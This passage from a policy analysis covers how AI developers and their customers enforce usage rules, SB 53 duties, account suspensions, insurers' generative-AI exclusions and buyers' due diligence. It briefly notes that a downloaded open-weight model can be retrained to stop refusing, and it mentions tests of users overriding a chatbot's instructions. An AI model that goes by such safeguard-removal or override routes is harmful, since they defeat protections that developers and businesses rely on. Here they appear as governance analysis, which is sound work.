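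> The Client will not use the Tool, or let anyone else use it, to design, make or improve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Client will give this rule in writing to everyone with a login, and will tell the Agency within 24 hours of learning that someone has broken it. The Agency may suspend a login or the Client's account if it reasonably believes that someone has broken the rule. The Client will repay the Agency for any third-party claim that results from a breach of the rule.

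The client then has to put the rule in its staff handbook.

| Who | What binds them | What a breach could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | SB 53 and its own framework | Up to $1 million if it doesn't do what it promised |
| Agency | Larkfield's commercial terms and usage policy | Its access to Tern, and the cost of claims against Larkfield |
| Client | The agency's clause | The tool, and the cost of claims passed on by the agency |
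| Employee | The staff handbook | Discipline or dismissal, and prosecution if the conduct was a crime |

Suppose Tern refuses to answer, and Larkfield's monitoring flags the request. No one is hurt, so there is no lawsuit. But the agency faces an immediate risk, because Larkfield can trace the request only to the agency's account. If Larkfield suspends that account, 40 clients lose their copywriting tool because of one question. If the agency includes a user code with each request, Larkfield can ask it to block one login instead. OpenAI already lets its customers attach such codes.

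If Tern had answered and someone had been poisoned, the victim might sue Larkfield. Under terms like Anthropic's, the agency would have to pay for the defense and any judgment, even though it never saw the request. It could then try to recover the money from the client under its own clause, if the client could afford to pay. Without that clause, the agency would probably bear most of the loss.

Only Larkfield could face a penalty under SB 53, and that would depend on what its framework promises. Missing one request would break a promise to stop every attempt at misuse, but not necessarily a promise to monitor for it.

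The agency could avoid much of this risk by replacing the open text box with a form that asks for a product, an audience and a tone. A form might also spare it from having to seek OpenAI's approval. Since November, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that let outsiders "directly access" its models, but not for apps that only use a model to run their features. A text box with nothing added but the agency's logo is close to direct access.

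A pest-control company's staff are much more likely to use the tool to write fake five-star reviews, which Anthropic also bans. If Larkfield had that rule, the same contracts would apply and the agency could still lose its account. But Larkfield could ignore fake reviews without breaking a framework that covers only catastrophic risks. The client would be directly responsible for the reviews under consumer law, including a federal rule that has banned fake reviews since 2024.

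### Are contracts a good way to enforce safety?

Developers can change their contracts faster than legislatures can change laws. OpenAI announced its latest policy changes on October 21, 2026, and they took effect 30 days later, whereas a legislature may need a year to change a definition. Contracts can also be more specific than statutes, covering details such as conveyor belts, which no frontier AI law mentions. And a developer can enforce its terms within minutes by cutting off access, without going to court.

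The same features make the arrangement one-sided. Customers pay for their users' breaches, but Anthropic doesn't pay for a mistaken suspension. Anthropic can also change its terms by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later, and customers can miss a change even if they check the contract they signed. The main commercial terms still carried a June 2025 date in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, but they incorporate the usage policy, which changed the next month. Disputes go to private arbitration, in San Francisco for American customers, though a customer may ask a court for an urgent order.

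In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at once at a company called Belo. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that Belo received an apparently automated email citing a policy violation without details, and could appeal only through a web form. Its chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly on X. The suspension was apparently a false positive, and Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours, though it isn't clear whether the appeal or the publicity prompted it to. Under Anthropic's standard terms, Belo would have no claim for the lost working time.

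Customers can't count on a warning before Anthropic suspends them. In its documentation, Anthropic mentions warnings in some cases but doesn't clearly promise one every time, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

SB 53 may make wrongful suspensions more common. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to enforce a promise in its framework, but not if it suspends an innocent customer. Commercial pressure discourages wrongful suspensions, because businesses that lose a day's work may move to a competitor, but it protects a large bank better than a 60-person company. Developers could fix most of what went wrong for Belo by giving a short statement of reasons and having a person reply within a day. They could still suspend an account first in a real emergency.

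### Models that customers can download

A developer can suspend customers who break its usage policy only if it controls the computers that run the model. A developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by letting anyone download the weights, so it can't see what users ask or suspend their access.

The developer can still attach a licence. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a set of downloadable medical models, forbids users to use the models in dangerous or illegal ways or to let others do so. It also covers "Model Derivatives", so it still binds a hospital supplier that retrains one of the models. But to enforce the policy, Google would have to discover a breach without any logs, identify the person responsible and sue. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone who wants to build a weapon, and that person can train the model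 to stop refusing.

Many businesses run open-weight models through a hosting company, which can monitor and suspend those businesses under its own terms. A suspended customer can move to another host or run the model on its own servers. After Belo's suspension, many commenters recommended running models locally for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware. Strict enforcement by the developers of closed models could therefore push some customers toward models that nobody monitors.

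SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight frontier models, so their developers must still publish any general restrictions on use. A large developer that plans such a release should rely on safeguards it can apply beforehand, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. After the release, it can't keep a promise in its framework to cut off anyone who misuses the model.

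## How companies that buy AI models adapt to laws that do not bind them

Law firms began advising companies that use AI models about California's SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it. Their advice is not legally binding, so no state agency will check whether companies have followed it, and there is little evidence that many have.

### What lawyers advise

Most of the alerts start with the documents that developers now have to publish. In *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips told employers to start asking AI vendors about SB 53-style frameworks and incident reporting. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) was more tentative, saying companies "may consider" setting up a procedure for reviewing these documents and adding contract terms that require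 developers to supply them. Such a term adds little when the document is already on the developer's website, but it is more useful when a company buys from a software vendor that builds on someone else's model.

A contract can add much more on incidents, because the state laws give customers no right to incident reports. Customers will get notice only if the vendor agrees to give it, although Clearwater's *Unlocking AI Transparency* tells companies that SB 53 will give them access to "incident reporting from their AI vendors". Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* has the fullest plan, advising buyers to identify which suppliers are frontier developers and require them to certify compliance, provide transparency reports and audit summaries, and give notice of safety incidents by a set deadline.

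A buyer who wants such a clause should write its own definition of an incident, because the statutory definition would cover almost nothing likely to happen to a shop. A retailer would want to hear about leaked customer conversations, or about an update that made its chatbot invent discounts. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* tells buyers to watch who is liable under the contract for privacy incidents and data breaches, which is closer to these concerns.

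Shumaker also tells companies to align their internal procedures with developers' 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines. The advice makes some sense even though customers don't have to file these reports, because a buyer who waits four days to pass on a warning delays everyone else. Customers also have their own deadlines, such as the 72 hours that European privacy law gives a company to report a breach of personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends writing those deadlines into the vendor's contract.

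Lawyers at Jackson Lewis warned employers on the California Workplace Law Blog that vendors might have to adjust or suspend services to comply with SB 53's incident rules. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to switch off a model after an incident, though a developer might choose to. A backup plan is still worth having, because a developer can also suspend a customer for breaking its usage policy. If the backup is a second developer's model, someone has to test it in advance, because it will answer the same questions differently. For many shops, a contact form and enough staff to answer it would be an adequate backup.

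Vendors may also want new promises from buyers. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) expects contracts to require customers to use a model only for disclosed purposes, report misuse and cooperate with audits. A customer that resells the model inside its own product would then need a flow-down clause to pass those duties on to its own customers. McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* also predicts stronger security terms and shorter notice periods.

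Some of the advice to buyers overstates what the law requires. The California Workplace Law Blog says transparency reports must contain independent evaluations, but SB 53 only requires large developers to summarize how involved outside evaluators were. Jason Schloetzer, a business professor at Georgetown University, told CIO Dive that companies fine-tuning large models might have to hire outside auditors, although SB 53 does not require audits.

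### What buyers are known to do

No public survey appears to measure how many downstream firms have requested a frontier AI framework, read one, or changed a contract because of SB 53. The available surveys cover broader questions, and the two with known samples predate the law.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). It found that 77% of their organizations were working on AI governance. The share may be lower among companies in general, because people who answer a governance survey probably work at companies that care about governance. About half of the respondents said that a lack of understanding of AI made the work harder.

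EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, asked more directly about purchasing in a May 2025 poll that drew 270 responses. In it, 49% said their institution's purchasing process accounted for AI products. Among those with AI purchasing procedures, only 36% reviewed a product again after buying it, although a vendor can replace the underlying model at any time. Far more checked data security (86%) than algorithmic bias (30%). Large institutions were ahead of small ones, by 44% to 27%. Both figures are below the overall 49%, so they must have a different base, and only the direction of the gap is very informative.

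Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that terms specific to AI were rare. Many of those agreements predate SB 53, and companies generally file only their most important ones, so the search doesn't show what an ordinary retailer signed in 2026.

Buyers do negotiate some commercial terms. In a survey reported in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Supply Chain Leaders Struggle to Keep up With AI Spend Control*, 39% of organizations had added clauses on moving their data to another vendor, 36% had shortened their contracts and 16% had pushed for a cap on costs. These results show that customers can win concessions, but not whether they asked for any on safety.

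Government buyers are the best documented. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 mostly local public bodies in the US, publishes a FactSheet of 23 questions for AI vendors, which any buyer can copy. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Vendors described intended uses fairly well, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score in that area. But 22 got the lowest score on training data, and 21 included no performance results. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

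This is partly because of who fills in the form and why. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine vendor representatives, including a marketing lead. Several vendors treated the FactSheet as a chance to stand out from competitors, while others worried that a rival could obtain their answers through a public records request. Many had also built their products on another company's model and couldn't disclose what that company had never told them.

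In December 2025 the White House budget office also told federal agencies buying large language models to obtain the vendor's usage policy and a model or system card, among other things. The office was carrying out a presidential order on political neutrality in AI, not a safety law. The federal government is a large enough buyer to demand these documents whether or not California requires anyone to publish them.

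### Insurers' exclusions for generative AI

Insurers have reacted to AI more visibly than buyers have. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so an ordinary liability policy with no AI exclusion might cover a loss that AI caused. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for much of the US industry, released three optional exclusions for general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes a description of them from Verisk, ISO's parent company. The examples in the table are invented.

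| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI | A loss it might exclude |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A bookcase falls on a child after a shop's chatbot said it needed no wall bracket |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement copies a competitor's slogan |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under coverage for products and completed work | An AI-written assembly leaflet leaves out a step and a bed collapses |

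Advertising injury includes libel and some kinds of copying in advertisements, so the second form applies to work that marketing departments do. The forms define generative AI broadly, as any trained system that can create content or responses, including text and images (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Some insurers write their own definitions, which may also name autonomous agents, and Independent Agent expects litigation over these definitions (*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*).

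Lyons thinks insurers have a real problem to solve, because AI can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. A chatbot that misdescribes a bookcase can mislead every customer who asks about it, not just the one family a salesperson would have misled.

It isn't clear how many businesses have lost coverage. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state filings of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force (Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the large insurers that had filed by April. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion in one state but doesn't put it on anyone's policy, so the headline of Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, goes further than the count supports. Alana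 McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that how widely the exclusions are used may not be known until policies come up for renewal. A think tank's report in September found that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

Other insurance policies may fill part of the gap. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property policies could cover business interruption involving AI, but also reports that the insurer Berkley has introduced an AI exclusion labelled "Absolute". Trades Coverage found no replacement product that state regulators had approved.

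None of this depends on the frontier AI laws. The ISO exclusions apply to small models as well as frontier models, and they make no exception for customers who chose a careful developer, so a retailer with a complete file of system cards could still have no insurance for the bookcase.

### A furniture retailer buys a chatbot

Suppose a furniture retailer's marketing team wants a chatbot to answer shoppers' questions, and a software vendor offers one built on a frontier model. The retailer first has to find out whose model it is, which may be difficult. LaCasse's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* reports that the privacy company DataGrail reviewed 2,400 business software providers that advertise AI features and found that 63.6% failed to disclose properly which other companies processed data for them. DataGrail has a commercial interest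 in this finding because it sells software for managing the problem.

If the vendor names an OpenAI model, the retailer can look up its system card. OpenAI's GPT-5 System Card, from August 2025, is a useful example because it covers a general-purpose model and came out before SB 53 became law. The table compares it with six questions the retailer might ask.

| The retailer's question | What OpenAI disclosed in the card | Does it answer the question? |
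|---|---|---|
| Could a shopper use the chatbot to get help with a biological weapon? | Test results, outside assessments and safeguards | Mostly |
| Can a shopper talk it into ignoring our instructions? | Tests of whether users could override a business's instructions | Partly, since the retailer's own instructions may be weaker |
| How often will it say something false about our furniture? | Rates of factual error, compared with earlier models | Partly, since none of the tests used the retailer's products |
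| Will it treat shoppers differently because of race or sex? | Results from a standard question-and-answer test for stereotypes | Barely |
| Who can read our customers' conversations? | How OpenAI filtered personal information from training data | No |
| Could its answers copy someone's work, and who pays if they do? | Broad categories of training data | No |

Only the first question is about catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish the tests behind the next three answers, so the law would let OpenAI leave them out of a future card. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of what New York will require doesn't mention accuracy, bias or privacy either.

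The retailer is much more likely to get into trouble over the last four questions than the first. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. The sum was small, but a shop that misdescribes a product to thousands of people could face a consumer-protection suit.

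Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all posted disclosures, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found them too vague to guarantee protection of copyright or personal data. Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material. The retailer would get more protection from a contract in which the vendor promises to pay for copyright claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends such a promise, along with a ban on using the customer's data for training.

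For false product claims, the retailer can run its own test. It could take 200 real questions from last year's support emails, put them to the chatbot, and have experienced sales staff mark the answers. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If a test of *n* questions produces no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3/*n*:

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

At 5,000 questions a month, that could still mean 75 wrong answers. The retailer might therefore let the chatbot discuss colors and delivery times but send questions about wall brackets, weight limits and refunds to a person. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

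### Who does the work

No law tells the retailer how to divide this work. One sensible arrangement would be:

| Department | Before the purchase | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Decides which subjects the chatbot may discuss and writes the test questions | Reads a sample of conversations every week |
| Purchasing | Finds out whose model it is, saves the system card and terms, and asks the insurance broker about exclusions | Reopens the review when the model changes |
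| Legal | Negotiates incident notice, limits on data use and payment for copyright claims | Handles complaints and notifies the insurer |
| Security | Limits the customer records the chatbot can reach and tries to override its instructions | Keeps someone on call who can switch it off |
| Personnel | Trains support staff to take over conversations | Gives staff a simple way to report bad answers |

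Purchasing should save dated copies of developers' documents, because developers revise them and don't always say so. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to frontier developers' safety frameworks. Sales staff also need a say, because they know that customers ask about wall brackets.

SB 53 doesn't require a retailer that only uses a model to update its whistleblower policies or set up an internal reporting system, and California's general whistleblower law already covers the retailer's staff. The personnel department may think it has to do both, because National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises "businesses working with frontier models" to update their whistleblower policies, and the California Workplace Law Blog recommends internal reporting systems for employers. An easy way to report mistakes is still a good idea, mainly because support agents will notice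 them first.

In the survey that Supply & Demand Chain Executive reported, the most common purchase time for AI was 16 to 20 weeks, compared with 7 to 10 for standard software. At that pace, a marketing team that wants a chatbot for the Christmas season would need to start buying by July.

A shop with six employees can't do most of this, and it will probably buy a chatbot with a credit card. EDUCAUSE's respondents warned colleagues against buying AI tools that way without a formal review. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how cheap purchases and subscriptions let AI into public institutions without triggering any review at all. The owner of a small shop is the whole review, so the useful question is which few tasks are worth an afternoon:

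- ask the vendor by email whose model it uses and whether it trains on customers' conversations, and keep the reply;
- ask the insurance broker, also in writing, whether the policy has a generative AI exclusion;
- try 30 real customer questions, including the awkward ones;
- restrict the chatbot to the shop's own product pages and send refunds and safety questions to a person;
- learn how to turn it off.

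The owner can skip the frontier AI framework. An owner who wants to compare developers could use an existing comparison such as *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which checks whether developers disclose things like guidance for responsible use and how they enforce their usage policies. The owner can't negotiate the terms, but can choose a vendor with tolerable ones and pay by the month.

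### Does mandatory disclosure help buyers?

Supporters of disclosure laws think the laws give customers information they could never have obtained through negotiation. Clearwater calls the access "unprecedented" and expects buyers to use it to compare vendors and negotiate better contracts. Onit's *Summary of SB 53* tells purchasing teams to request and evaluate system cards and safety frameworks. Publication removes one advantage that large buyers have, because the six-person shop can read the same framework as a bank.

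Large developers also face a legal penalty over their documents, while a vendor that exaggerates on a GovAI FactSheet risks less. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders often can't confirm what a developer reports, but argues that the reports leave a written record that regulators and others can use if a claim turns out to be false. However, Lily Li, a lawyer, told CIO Dive that companies could be at risk if they don't keep up with the use restrictions their vendors publish.

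Some doubt that buyers can do much with the documents. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often lacked the expertise to interpret detailed answers, and that many of the answers they received contained little information. The researchers recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation with a vendor, and audits, pilots or tests to evaluate the product. *Fairness Theatre* similarly argues that public institutions often buy AI because they lack the staff to build it, and so also lack the staff to judge it.

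FactSheets are voluntary and mostly come from smaller vendors, so they may be a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google will publish under threat of a fine. AB 2013 is a better guide because it is mandatory and covers those developers, and they answered it vaguely. Requiring a document seems to get it published without making it specific. SB 53 may do somewhat better, since developers had already been publishing detailed system cards. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate compliance frameworks suggest that they may put their vaguest promises in the documents the law enforces.

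Large vendors do sometimes negotiate. Customers won changes to Anthropic's data retention rule in 2026, and some buyers have won better commercial terms. But most of these cases involved large customers, or many customers at once, and a retailer with one chatbot has less bargaining power.

On present evidence, disclosure probably helps buyers indirectly. Few retailers will read a framework closely enough to catch a broken promise, but the Midas Project did so within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, and retailers can learn of such findings from the news. This helps with catastrophic risk but does almost nothing for routine matters, such as a customer's question about a bookcase.

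Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Bloomberg Law could repeat its contract search on agreements signed after January 2026 and count clauses on incident notice. If these clauses became more common, including in small companies' contracts, that would strengthen the supporters' argument about bargaining power. Researchers could also survey purchasing departments, asking for a decision that a system card had changed and the paperwork to show it, since most people will say they read the documents.

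Researchers could test the sceptics' main claim by giving purchasing staff two developers' frameworks, one with specific promises and one with vague ones, and asking which developer had committed to more. Half the staff could also get a one-page guide to reading them. If only those with the guide chose correctly, buyers would need help reading the documents more than extra disclosures. If neither group could tell the difference, the case for independent audits like Illinois's would be much stronger.
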